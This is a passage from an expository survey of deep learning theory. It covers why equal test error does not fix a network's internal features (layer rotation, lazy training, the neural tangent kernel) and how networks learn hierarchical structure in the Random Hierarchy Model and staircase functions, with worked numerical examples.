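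Göring and colleagues write of a representation's quality that "The bound measures that quality; it does not create it." They say it is an open question how gradient descent reliably produces good representations. The quality they measure also concerns the output classes. Two scene classifiers could get the same bound even if one places photographs of hangars close together because it detects airplanes in all of them, and the other because it detects curved roofs.

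The rotation test by Bau and colleagues removed most of the concepts in AlexNet's single units without changing its outputs. Rotating a layer preserves the distances between representations, and therefore their nearest neighbors. It also preserves the number of directions in which the activations vary and the Wasserstein distance that He and colleagues use. None of these measures can therefore distinguish a layer with an airplane unit from one in which the same information lies along a combination of units. They can distinguish good class geometry from bad, but class geometry is a coarser property than the set of concepts a network has.

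### Disagreement about what remains to be explained

Researchers disagree about whether this explains generalization. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that existing theory accounts well for neural network behavior that many people find puzzling, including the ability to fit noise and still generalize. He points to PAC-Bayes bounds and to bounds for countable sets of hypotheses, like the one with P(h) above. His central idea is a soft inductive bias, which allows a very flexible set of solutions but favors simple ones that fit the data. For example, a polynomial of very high degree with stronger penalties on its higher powers can fit random noise, but it produces a smooth curve when the data allow one.

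The random-label result is then less of a paradox. A network that memorizes random labels has a long description and a vacuous bound. Training the same architecture on real labels may produce one with a short description and a good bound. The number of possible networks matters little if training finds one of the simple ones. Wilson does not claim that this explains everything about deep learning, and he names representation learning as one of the ways in which neural networks are relatively distinctive. His argument about generalization is therefore compatible with concept formation being unexplained.

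Simon and colleagues, who argued in 2026 for a theory of "learning mechanics", object that such accounts do not explain how the preference for simple solutions arises. A compression bound, for example, applies to any compressible network, however it was produced. Simon and colleagues list the definition of a feature and the kind of complexity that training minimizes as open problems. Zhao's survey of the mathematics of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), similarly treats what a network can represent, what training selects and how well the result generalizes as separate questions. It adds internal feature structure as a topic beyond the classical theory.

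Wilson is right that a bound can explain why a given simple network has low test error without explaining how training found it. Simon and colleagues are also right that we need that missing explanation to predict which network training will find. The explanation matters more for concepts, because many simple networks may fit the same data.

Simplicity might still favor shared concepts. Suppose it takes 2,000 bits to describe an airplane detector. A scene classifier with a separate detector for each of five aviation classes would need 10,000 bits, while one with a single shared detector would need 2,000. If we ignore the rest of the network, sharing lowers the bound for 50,000 images from 0.26 to 0.12. This would give the task-demand explanation a mathematical reason for reuse, provided that training tends to produce networks with shorter descriptions. But a shared detector for the texture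 of concrete would give the same bound of 0.12 if it also took 2,000 bits to describe and worked equally well on the training images.

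## Equal test error with different internal features

A network's test error depends only on its outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input therefore have the same test error, even if their hidden layers represent different things, so we can't tell from the error which of the two we have. A proof of low error could describe a network's features in an intermediate step, but its conclusion would also hold for a network with the same outputs and without those features.

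### Rotating a layer

Suppose a hidden layer has two linear units, which pass on their weighted sums without a nonlinearity. One unit has the value w, which is 1 if a photograph shows a wheel and 0 if it doesn't. The other has the value f, which does the same for fur. The next layer computes two scores:

car = 3w − f and cat = 3f − w.

Rotating the layer by 45 degrees replaces the two units with mixtures of both,

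p = (w + f)/√2 and q = (f − w)/√2,

and the next layer can undo the rotation by using different weights:

car = √2 p − 2√2 q and cat = √2 p + 2√2 q.

| Photograph | w (wheel) | f (fur) | p | q | Car score | Cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 3 | −1 |
| A cat | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1 | 3 |
| A cat on a car | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both networks give the scores in the last two columns, but the rotated one has no wheel unit and no fur unit. A penalty on squared weights would not favor either network, because the squares of the four output weights add up to 20 in both, and rotation also preserves the sum of the squared weights leading into the layer. Any linear hidden layer can be rotated in this way without changing the output or the penalty. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices before and after the layer and Q is a rotation, then (W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁) =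 W₂W₁. Bau and colleagues used the same identity when they rotated a layer of AlexNet.

After the rotation, no single unit represents the concept, but a linear probe can still find it because (p − q)/√2 equals w. The example therefore shows that a network's outputs do not determine what its individual units represent, but it leaves open whether the outputs determine which concepts a linear probe can find.

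The other limit is that most networks apply a nonlinearity to each unit. If every hidden unit replaced negative values with zero, as a rectified linear unit (ReLU) does, the rotated network would lose the value −0.71 for the photograph of a car. Both scores would then be 1, and the network could no longer distinguish the car from a cat. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe several changes that do preserve a ReLU network's outputs exactly, such as swapping two units along with their weights, or multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. A wheel unit still responds to wheels after either change.

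Adding units can also leave the network's outputs exactly the same. An engineer could duplicate the wheel unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a unit that responds selectively to any chosen feature and set its outgoing weights to zero. A study that tested only for selective responses would count the zero-weight unit as a detector, even though switching it off would not change the network's outputs.

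### Similarity in linear networks

Networks with the same outputs can also differ in which photographs their hidden layers represent as similar. If the fur unit in the example had incoming weights ten times as large and outgoing weights a tenth as large, the scores would stay the same. But the hidden layer would represent the cat on a car as (1, 10), at a distance of 1 from the cat and 10 from the car, whereas in the original network it was equally far from both.

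Braun and colleagues calculated how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks. They compared networks using a table of the inner products between the hidden representations of every pair of inputs. Rotation leaves this table unchanged, so two networks with different tables organize their inputs differently. Among all the networks that fit the training data as well as possible, the table can take almost any form. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still correctly linked the items to their positions in a hierarchy.

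They then looked for a requirement that would make the table reflect the task. They prove that networks with the lowest possible error on a second data set can still have arbitrary tables, so low error on new data is not enough. Resistance to noise in the inputs isn't enough either, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁.

Resistance to noise in the weights is enough. The hidden activations multiply any noise in the outgoing weights, and the outgoing weights multiply any noise in the incoming ones. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss therefore grows with

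‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the training inputs, so the first term is the total squared size of the hidden activations. All networks that minimize this sum have the same table, and the training data determine it. In the hierarchy task, items that are close in the hierarchy also have similar representations in these networks. The layer can still rotate freely, so single units remain undetermined.

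This result gives the training-bias explanation a possible mechanism, because training methods that favor small weights would also favor this kind of organization. It also suggests why PAC-Bayes bounds based on noisy weights may be more informative about representations than test error is. But Braun and colleagues analyze the set of solutions, not how training reaches one of them. They also describe the preference for robust solutions as an inductive bias, which a network need not have.

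They also tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST. They changed a trained network so that its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while every training image kept its predicted class. Keeping the predicted classes is a looser requirement than keeping all outputs the same, and it doesn't cover test images. In a stricter experiment, they used only changes that preserve the outputs exactly. The test error stayed the same, but networks with rescaled or added units got worse faster when noise disturbed their weights. The results in linear networks therefore seem to extend at least partly to nonlinear networks.

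### The same picture from two networks

Braun and colleagues constructed their unusual networks deliberately, whereas *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks found by two different search methods. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the center, and returning the pixel's color. The picture shows the network's output for every input on the grid, so two networks that draw the same picture behave identically on those inputs. Each hidden unit's activations also form a picture, so a researcher can see what the unit contributes.

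One network came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time. Visitors chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm produced altered versions of the networks that drew them, sometimes with extra units or connections. The process had no target picture, but after many generations it produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as a standard layered network that does the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layered architecture to draw the skull, starting from random weights and using 100,000 steps of gradient descent.

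The evolved network and the network trained by gradient descent output skulls that look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the other network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and nothing is symmetric until the output.

Kumar and colleagues swept individual weights through a range of values and redrew the picture each time. Changing some weights in the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or made an eye wink, while the rest of the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, the sweeps distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. The paper shows selected sweeps, but Kumar and colleagues published the full set. They report similar differences for a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, changing a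 single weight swings the stem from side to side.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the two halves of the skull separately when it could use one computation for both. It is entangled because changing one thing, such as the apple's stem, also changes others that should be independent of it. They hypothesize that conventional training toward a fixed objective tends to produce such representations.

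A rotation of the hidden layers could in principle hide well-organized features, so Kumar and colleagues examined the directions along which each layer's activations vary most. They also changed the weights along random directions, a test that doesn't treat individual weights as special. The disorder remained in both tests, and it also appeared in networks that used only ReLU units, so the evolved architecture's unusual mix of sine, Gaussian and other functions is not the cause.

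Both skull networks have the same layered architecture and produce the same picture, so their internal differences must come from how the weights were found. This supports the general form of the training-bias explanation, but it counts against the idea that gradient descent by itself favors concepts, since evolution produced the nameable units. The experiment does not show which part of the evolutionary process was responsible. The visitors may have preferred symmetric pictures, and the networks started small and grew. Symmetry also appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a face. In an earlier study by Woolley and Stanley, the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to reproduce a given picture, so having no target may matter more than using evolution.

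Gradient descent can also learn different features from different starting weights. *Feature Kernel Distillation*, by He and Ozay, studies data in which each class has several attributes that could identify it. It extends a proof by Allen-Zhu and Li to show that a network's random starting weights bias it toward some of these attributes.

The skull result may not extend to large models. Training a network to draw one picture puts little pressure on it to reuse a computation across tasks, whereas a language model's training data includes arithmetic, for example, in many different settings. Convolution and attention also build some reuse into the architecture, and the skull networks have neither. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training one network on many skulls might produce a unified representation of symmetry, or might only produce more fracture.

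Their evidence from large models is mostly behavioral. GPT-3 added pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. The image generator in GPT-4o could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. We would expect such failures if a model had separate procedures for the two cases, but they could also occur if a shared procedure received a poor representation of ducks or ape hands.

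The skull example shows that a network can produce perfect output with fractured internal representations, but it doesn't show how common they are in large models. The interventions of Gurnee and colleagues on Claude give more direct evidence on this, and it is mixed. Claude used one variable for a country in several kinds of question, but it represented the language of a passage in more than one way.

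### Lazy training and the neural tangent kernel

In the previous examples, the hidden layers learned something, even if it was disorganized. In lazy training, a network fits its data while its hidden representations barely change from their random starting state.

The theory of lazy training starts from a linear approximation. Let f(x, θ) be the network's output for input x when its weights are θ, and let θ₀ be the starting weights. If training moves the weights only a little, then

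f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + φ(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where φ(x) lists how sensitive the output is to each weight at θ₀. The network's output is not linear in x, but in this approximation it is linear in the weights. Training then amounts to linear regression on the features φ(x), and these are fixed before training begins.

Linear regression on fixed features needs only the similarity between each pair of inputs, K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′). This function is called the neural tangent kernel. If we ignore the starting output, the trained network's prediction for a new input is

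f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y,

where X contains the training inputs and Y their labels. Suppose the training set has one photograph of a cat, labeled +1, and one of a dog, labeled −1, and their similarity is 0.5. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself. If a new photograph has a similarity of 0.7 to the cat and 0.4 to the dog, the formula gives 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the network predicts a cat.

The approximation becomes accurate for very wide networks whose starting weights are scaled in a certain way. Each output adds up the contributions of many units, so a tiny change in each unit is enough to fit the labels. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, a 2025 forum post, points out that realistic models are usually not in this regime. Even very wide networks can be outside it, because other ways of scaling the weights let them learn features.

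In the lazy regime, the theory can predict test error even though the features don't change. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 forum post, explains how by breaking the kernel down into eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ. During training, the error along each eigenfunction shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time. At t = 5, an eigenfunction with λ = 1 has less than 1% of its error left, while one with λ = 0.01 still has 95%.

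Networks also need fewer training examples to learn eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, so the test error falls quickly only if the correct answers depend mainly on these functions. For convolutional networks, these tend to be smooth functions of small image regions, which suits photographs because much of their useful information is local. This explains how a network can perform well even though its hidden units stay too close to their random starting state to become airplane detectors.

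### The feature learning gap

If networks with frozen features can generalize, we need to know when learned features actually help. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, a different paper from the one on nearest-neighbor bounds, define a feature learning gap for this purpose:

Δ(m) = (test error of the kernel predictor) − (test error of the network),

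where both learn from the same m training examples and the kernel comes from the network's own architecture. A positive gap means that the trained network does better than it would have done with the features it started with.

How well a predictor with frozen features matches a network's test error depends heavily on the task. On CIFAR-10, a kernel predictor performed about as well as the corresponding network, a wide ResNet, until the training set reached roughly 10,000 images. On staircase functions, in which each term builds on earlier ones, the corresponding network outperformed the kernel predictor by orders of magnitude after about 1,000 examples.

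Göring and colleagues then examined whether existing definitions of feature learning track this advantage. They group the definitions into three families:

- **Change in the tangent kernel.** These definitions compare the kernel before and after training. A large change means that the network has moved far from its linear approximation.
- **Properties of the last hidden layer.** The features are the eigenfunctions of the similarities between that layer's representations. Feature learning is strong if a few of them account for at least 95% of the trained function.
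- **Superposition.** The measure is how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. The value is 1 for a feature with its own dimension and close to 0 for one that shares its dimension with many others or that the network hasn't learned.

Göring and colleagues trained the same kind of network on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them, so a measure of useful features should clearly distinguish the two cases. On CIFAR-10, neither the change in the kernel nor the last-layer measure distinguished them. On staircase functions, the last-layer measure failed again. The kernel changed more with true labels once there were about 3,000 examples, but this difference disappeared when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100. They report that this left the test error largely unaffected, but also that the learning curves for true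 and shuffled labels became indistinguishable, and the two reports are hard to reconcile. This problem doesn't affect the CIFAR-10 result.

The descriptions of the evidence on superposition are also inconsistent. According to the text, a network trained on 20,000 examples with true labels has a useful sparse pattern in its first layer, with most values near zero and a few larger ones for the important features. This pattern is absent with shuffled labels and fades in deeper layers. But the caption of the histogram meant to illustrate this attributes the sparse pattern to shuffled labels and a diffuse one to true labels. The caption may describe a different layer, since it ends with a conclusion about the final one, or one of the descriptions may have the labels reversed.

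If the sparse pattern occurs with shuffled labels, it is useless as a sign of good features, because that network has a test loss of 6.4, compared with 0.0000002 for the network trained on true labels. If it occurs in the first layer with true labels, the measure does provide some information about their quality. Göring and colleagues object that even then a researcher would usually need to know the relevant input features in advance to recognize the pattern.

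ICML lists the paper under a stronger title, *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*. The experiments support this for the amount of feature learning, as current definitions measure it. But the large gap on staircase functions suggests that learned features are relevant to generalization. The gap also does not identify which features a network has learned. A network with zero gap may still have learned an airplane detector that did not improve its test error.

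### Language models with the same test loss

Networks with the same test error can still give different outputs, as long as they differ only on inputs that are missing from the test data or very rare in it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that statistical generalization is therefore not enough to understand language models. They describe large models as in a saturation regime, where training and test loss are both close to their minimum but many different models reach that minimum.

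They demonstrated this with a transformer trained on a small artificial language. Its sequences, such as "aabb", follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and an a never follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training or test data, and the test loss doesn't depend on how a model continues it. But a model can still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's.

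The trained transformer balanced the letters in 43.7% of its completions of such prompts, averaged over 20 training runs, while untrained models never did. Reizinger and colleagues also trained models with an additional objective that taught them either to follow the rule on these prompts or not to. All the models reached the same minimal test loss, but their success on the unfamiliar prompts varied widely. Low test loss therefore does not require the ability to apply the rule to unfamiliar prompts, so that ability must come from the architecture or the training process.

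Most prompts to real language models are very rare under the training data, but not impossible. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. For certain artificial data, they construct a model that answers long prompts of this kind incorrectly but has almost the same test loss as a model that learns in context. This is possible because rare errors barely raise the average loss. Halving the probability of a correct token adds about 0.69 to the loss on that token. If this happens once in a billion tokens, the average loss rises by less than a billionth.

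Even models with identical outputs can differ in what they learn next. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which language models with the same pre-training loss differed by 10% in accuracy after further training on a new task. This resembles Kumar and colleagues' concern about the skull, that small changes to a fractured network lead to noise, whereas small changes to a well-organized one lead to new faces.

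Reizinger and colleagues did not look for a counting variable inside their transformers. The models must compute different functions because their completions differ, but a model could balance the letters without representing their counts in any simple way. The results are most directly relevant to whether a model still applies a concept to unfamiliar data.

### Whether a theory of generalization must explain features

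Some researchers deny that this is a defect in theories of generalization. An earlier forum post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, criticized the tangent kernel and a related model based on Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions) for not learning features. When a commenter repeated the criticism under *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, another participant asked why a theory of generalization should explain features at all.

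The participant argued from Bayesian learning, which starts with a prior probability for every possible function and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Nothing in this calculation corresponds to learning a feature. A prior that led to the same predictions as trained networks would give researchers a useful theory of how networks generalize, even if the theory described no hidden units. Networks might form features only because this is an efficient way to approximate the ideal Bayesian calculation. The participant also doubted that feature learning explains why ordinary networks outperform their kernels, since the networks' implicit prior might just be a little better.

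The commenter replied that any such prior would probably explain features "explicitly or implicitly", because features are part of why trained networks work. For example, units that detect dog noses help a network classify dogs. Training on one task also helps with related tasks, which the commenter took to require learned features. It would be a strange coincidence if those features were useless for the original task.

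The rotation argument supports the participant's view. A prior over functions assigns the same probability to a function that scores cars and cats whether the network's hidden units represent wheels and fur separately or two mixtures of them. A theory based on such a prior could therefore predict every output correctly without predicting whether the network has a wheel unit.

The staircase results support the commenter on a different point. The frozen kernel needs far more data than the network there, so its prior can't match the network's performance. A prior that does match would have to favor functions built up in steps, and would thus contain information about which intermediate quantities are useful. It might predict, for instance, that a scene classifier's answers will depend on whether there is an airplane in the photograph. It would not settle whether the network computes this once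 and reuses it or computes it separately for hangars and runways, because both arrangements can produce the same function.

A prior can also be accurate but uninformative about concepts. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* considers an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level, and whether it would pursue the coin or the end of the level if the coin were moved. The post presents the kernel as a precise description of a network's preference for simple functions, but acknowledges that abstract concepts are very hard to express using the kernel's eigenfunctions, which were mostly sine waves in its example.

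Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, reports evidence that feature directions can be found in the eigenvectors of the empirical tangent kernel, which is calculated from an actual network of finite width. Unlike the frozen kernel of the lazy regime, this kernel can change as the network learns. A kernel calculated after training may therefore contain concepts that were absent at the start, but it describes the result of training rather than predicting it.

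## Theorems for data and tasks built from nested parts

A theory that predicts which features a network will form has to start from the data, the labels and the training procedure, because these exist before training. Several groups have therefore designed artificial data with known latent variables to check whether a network recovers them. Most of these data consist of parts within parts, as an airfield contains airplanes and an airplane has wings. The results are the strongest formal support for the data-structure explanation, but they also show that having latent variables in the data is not sufficient, because a network can fail to find them.

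### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a procedure for generating labeled inputs. It starts from a class and expands it L times, each time replacing every symbol with an ordered group of s symbols from the level below, chosen at random from m equally likely options. For example, "airfield" might become "airplane, runway" or "hangar, windsock", and "airplane" might become "wing, tail" or "propeller, cockpit". The network receives only the lowest-level symbols and the class, so the symbols in between are latent variables.

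Cagnetta and colleagues call the different expansions of a symbol "synonyms". They draw each symbol's expansions at random, but no two symbols share an expansion, so the lowest level of an input determines every symbol above it, including the class.

Suppose there are 8 classes, 8 symbols at each level, m = 8 synonyms, groups of s = 2 symbols, and L = 3 levels of expansion. A class expands into 2 symbols, then 4, then 8. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 expansions with 8 options each, so there are 8 × 8⁷ = 8⁸ distinct inputs, or about 16.8 million. A learner that memorized inputs one by one would need a large share of them. For a deep network, Cagnetta and colleagues predict a sample complexity of

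P* ≃ n_c × m^L,

where n_c is the number of classes. In the example this is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 inputs, about 0.02% of the total.

Such a saving has to come from the nested structure, because smoothness can't explain it. Changing one low-level symbol often changes the class, so a network that relied on similar inputs having similar labels would do badly.

### How synonyms become detectable

The input in the example has four pairs of low-level symbols. Each symbol one level up can be represented by any of 8 synonyms, drawn from the 64 possible pairs. The synonym is chosen at random, so it gives no information about the class beyond what the higher symbol gives. All 8 synonyms therefore have the same correlation with the class. Pairs that stand for different symbols almost always have different correlations, because the rules are random. Someone who knew how often each pair occurred with each class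 could sort the pairs into synonym groups without seeing any latent variables.

With a limited number of examples, the differences between groups have to exceed the sampling noise. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate both:

- **Signal.** With 8 choices at each of 3 levels, 512 routes lead from a given class to the first pair. Spread over 64 pairs, that is 8 routes per pair on average. If the routes were independent, the number would vary by about √8, or 35% of its average. The probability of a class given a particular pair would then typically be between 8% and 17%, where guessing would give 12.5%.
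- **Noise.** There are 8 × 64 = 512 combinations of a class and a first pair, so P training examples contain each combination about P/512 times. The relative error of such a count is about 1/√(P/512).

The two are equal when P/512 = 8, so P = 4,096. For general values, the same calculation gives n_c × m^L.

Gradient descent can use these correlations. Cagnetta and colleagues analyze a very wide two-layer network that sees only the first pair of each input and has a separate input for every possible pair. After one step of gradient descent, a hidden unit's response to the pair μ has changed in proportion to

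Σ a_α × (N(μ, α) − N(μ)/n_c) / P,

where the sum runs over the classes α, a_α is the unit's outgoing weight to class α, N(μ, α) counts the training examples of class α that begin with μ, and N(μ) counts all those that begin with μ. Synonyms have the same counts except for sampling noise, so the unit's response to them changes by the same amount. With enough data, the hidden layer stops distinguishing between them, although no label mentions synonyms.

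Once the lowest-level synonyms are grouped, the same problem remains with one fewer level. It needs only about 8 × 8² = 512 examples, so a training set large enough for the lowest level is more than large enough for the others. A purpose-built clustering method could find the lowest-level groups from about √n_c × m^L examples, or 1,450 in this case, so networks are predicted to need more examples than finding these groups requires.

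### Deep, shallow and lazy networks

To find out whether real networks group synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues defined the synonymic sensitivity of layer k to synonyms at level l:

S_{k,l} = ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²⟩.

Here f_k(x) is the layer's representation of input x, x′ is the same input with every level-l group replaced with a random synonym, y is an unrelated input, and the brackets denote averages. A value of 0 means replacing groups with synonyms doesn't change the representation. A value of 1 means it changes the representation as much as replacing the whole input.

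They trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on many versions of the model. Test error fell below a tenth of its value for random guessing at a training-set size that closely followed n_c × m^L and did not depend on the number of symbols. The second layer's sensitivity to the lowest-level synonyms dropped at the same training-set size. In the example with 8 classes, the second layer became insensitive to the lowest-level synonyms and the third to those one level up. This may explain why wheels come after edges and before cars, since each grouping takes the output of the previous one as its input.

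In the cases tested, the result required both depth and feature learning. Two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with input length. Deep networks in the lazy regime had the same difficulty, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy.

In the third comparison, Cagnetta and colleagues kept the hierarchy but chose the rules so that every group of symbols, at every level, was equally common in all classes. The latent variables still determined the label, but in most cases the deep networks' error stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. This is the clearest evidence against the simple form of the data-structure explanation. Networks recovered the latent variables only when those variables were visibly correlated with the labels.

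In the worked example, the 8 symbols at each level have 8 expansions each, which together cover all 64 possible pairs. Every string of eight low-level symbols therefore occurs with the same probability, and without the labels the inputs would look completely random. The latent variables exist only in the relation between inputs and classes, which fits the task-demand explanation at least as well. If each symbol had only 4 expansions, half of all pairs would never occur, and the inputs themselves would contain traces of the hierarchy. Only this second version could help explain why the kitchen generator formed object units without labels.

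### Proofs for layer-by-layer training

Most of these results are measurements, supported by a heuristic calculation of signal and noise. Cagnetta and colleagues proved only that one gradient step groups synonyms in their simplified two-layer network. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn the whole hierarchy from about m^L examples, apart from factors that grow more slowly.

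Their network has one layer for each level of the hierarchy, and they train the layers one at a time, starting with the lowest. Each layer learns to predict the class from the first group of s symbols alone, so its output for a group approaches the list of class probabilities given that group. In the example, the lowest layer turns a pair into a list of 8 probabilities, which is nearly the same for all 8 synonyms. A fixed random nonlinear function then maps lists that differ to nearly perpendicular vectors, so the next layer can treat each cluster of lists as a new symbol. Ren and colleagues prove that the errors do not grow out of control from one layer to the next.

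They describe three conditions under which this strategy should work for other hierarchical data:

- The output has to correlate with the lower-level parts, so that a low layer can learn something before the layers above it have learned anything.
- The low layer must not distort its features by trying to fit what only the higher layers can compute.
- Fitting the output has to produce features that later layers can use to tell the parts apart.

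This theorem derives the representation from the data and the training procedure, whereas the generalization bounds discussed earlier take a measured property of a trained network as an input. Low test error follows because the representation groups synonyms correctly, so the same argument explains both the features and the generalization.

The proof assumes a good deal about the data. Each group of symbols has only one possible parent, the lower-level parts are independent of the label once their parent is known, and groups that are not synonyms have class probabilities that differ by at least a certain amount. The network is also given s in advance, and the training procedure is unusual because it trains every layer to predict the class directly. The evidence that ordinary training of all layers together produces the same representations, and that shallow networks fail, is still experimental.

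The proof also indicates which variables to expect, because the network learns what each part implies about the class. This procedure would not separate two symbols with the same class probabilities, and the third assumption about the data excludes such cases. Training a scene classifier this way would favor distinguishing airplanes from trucks, but not two types of airliner that appeared equally often in every type of scene.

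Training one layer at a time can fail if a low layer does distort its features. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent, normally distributed numbers with variance 1. The useful low-level feature is a = x₁² + x₂x₃, and the correct output is a + 0.1a². A first layer that can compute only quadratic functions of the inputs can't represent a², but it can reduce its error by imitating part of it. Its best fit to the output is

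1.6x₁² + 1.2x₂x₃ + 0.1x₂² + 0.1x₃² − 0.4.

The two parts of a now have unequal weights, and two irrelevant squares have appeared. Training the second layer on this feature, with the first layer fixed, would carry the error into every layer above.

If the layers train together, the second layer learns to supply most of the 0.1a² term. The first layer then has less left to fit, so its feature moves closer to a, which in turn improves the second layer. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li call this backward feature correction. In 2023 they proved that deep residual networks, in which later layers add to the output of earlier ones, can learn such nested quadratic functions. Ren and colleagues point out that the proof needs a highly specialized training algorithm. But it describes a benefit of joint training, since higher layers can improve the features of lower ones as well as build on them. This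 would be a form of the training-bias explanation, and Ren and colleagues leave combining it with their own proof to future work.

### Staircase functions

The nested structure can also lie entirely in the task. Take inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ that are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, along with any number of irrelevant inputs of the same kind. The correct output is the staircase function

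f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues introduced the staircase property in 2021 to explain how hierarchical structure can guide deep learning. The function to be learned is a sum of terms, and each term after the first multiplies the previous one by a new input. The idea is that learning each term makes the next one learnable.

Gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weight on xᵢ according to how strongly xᵢ correlates with the correct output f, over the inputs for which the unit is active. If the unit's starting weights are very small, it is equally active for all inputs at first. The average of f × x₁ is then 1, while the averages of f × x₂ and f × x₃ are 0, so only the weight on x₁ grows. Once that weight has grown, a suitable offset makes the unit active only when x₁ = +1. On those inputs f equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, a shorter staircase that begins with x₂.

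| Inputs for which the unit is active | f on those inputs | Correlation with x₁ | Correlation with x₂ | Correlation with x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = +1 | 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃ | constant input | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ = x₂ = +1 | 2 + x₃ | constant input | constant input | 1 |

This simplified account leaves out the network's own output, which gradient descent subtracts from f. Subtracting the terms the network has already learned does not change which input comes next.

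If the output is x₁x₂x₃ alone, none of the three inputs correlates with it. Even when a unit is active only for x₁ = +1, the output over those examples is x₂x₃, which correlates with neither x₂ nor x₃. Training therefore has almost no signal for adjusting the weights until the network has found two of the right inputs by chance. Three factors hidden among 100 inputs allow 161,700 combinations, which is manageable, but ten factors allow about 17 trillion. Products of this kind are parity problems. The hierarchy that Cagnetta and colleagues stripped of its correlations reduces to parity when it has two classes, two synonyms and two symbols per level.

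The staircase shows why intermediate variables form during training. A network learns the product x₁x₂ on its way to x₁x₂x₃ only because x₁x₂ contributes to the output by itself. The inputs are independent coin flips with no latent variables behind them, but the task gives partial credit for partial answers. A network that learns features can use this partial credit, while the frozen kernel described earlier could not do so efficiently. A scene classifier gets similar partial credit if detecting a runway improves its guesses before it can recognize an airplane.

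### Features from class-relevant patterns

The structure of the inputs matters more in Shi's 2024 thesis, *Understanding Training and Adaptation in Feature Learning*. Each input is a sum of hidden patterns, some relevant to the class and others only background. The label depends on the relevant patterns, for instance on whether an odd number of them is present. Shi proves that a two-layer network learns useful features in the first gradient step and improves them in the second, after which the output layer learns to classify with them.

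One lower bound shows that linear models with a practical number of features fixed in advance can't match the network. Another shows that a broad class of efficient algorithms also fails if the inputs lose their special structure, so that the relevant patterns no longer individually reveal the label. The network's advantage over fixed features is therefore proven in this setting, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues measured it for the hierarchy model.

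However, the features that emerge combine patterns instead of detecting each one separately. In the experiments with odd and even labels, the target feature is the sum of all the relevant patterns, so a unit with these weights measures roughly how many of them are present, which is all the task requires. If the patterns were a propeller, a windsock and a hangar door, the unit would respond to all three, and someone looking for an airplane detector would not find one. The proof shows that training finds useful features, but these need not match the parts a person would name.

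### Sparse inputs and deformations

Images differ from strings of symbols in that their parts can shift a little without changing the class. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added this to the hierarchy by inserting blank symbols. Each informative symbol comes with s₀ blanks and can take any of the s₀ + 1 positions among them. For a convolutional network, they found a sample complexity of about

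(s₀ + 1)² × n_c × m^L,

up to a constant. Without weight sharing, so that a network has to learn each position's filters separately, the first factor was (s₀ + 1)^L, along with another factor that depends on s and L. With one blank per symbol and five levels, blanks make the task 4 times as demanding for the convolutional network and 32 times for the other. This is a measurable role for the architecture explanation, although Tomasini and Wyart could not explain why the exponent for convolutional networks is 2.

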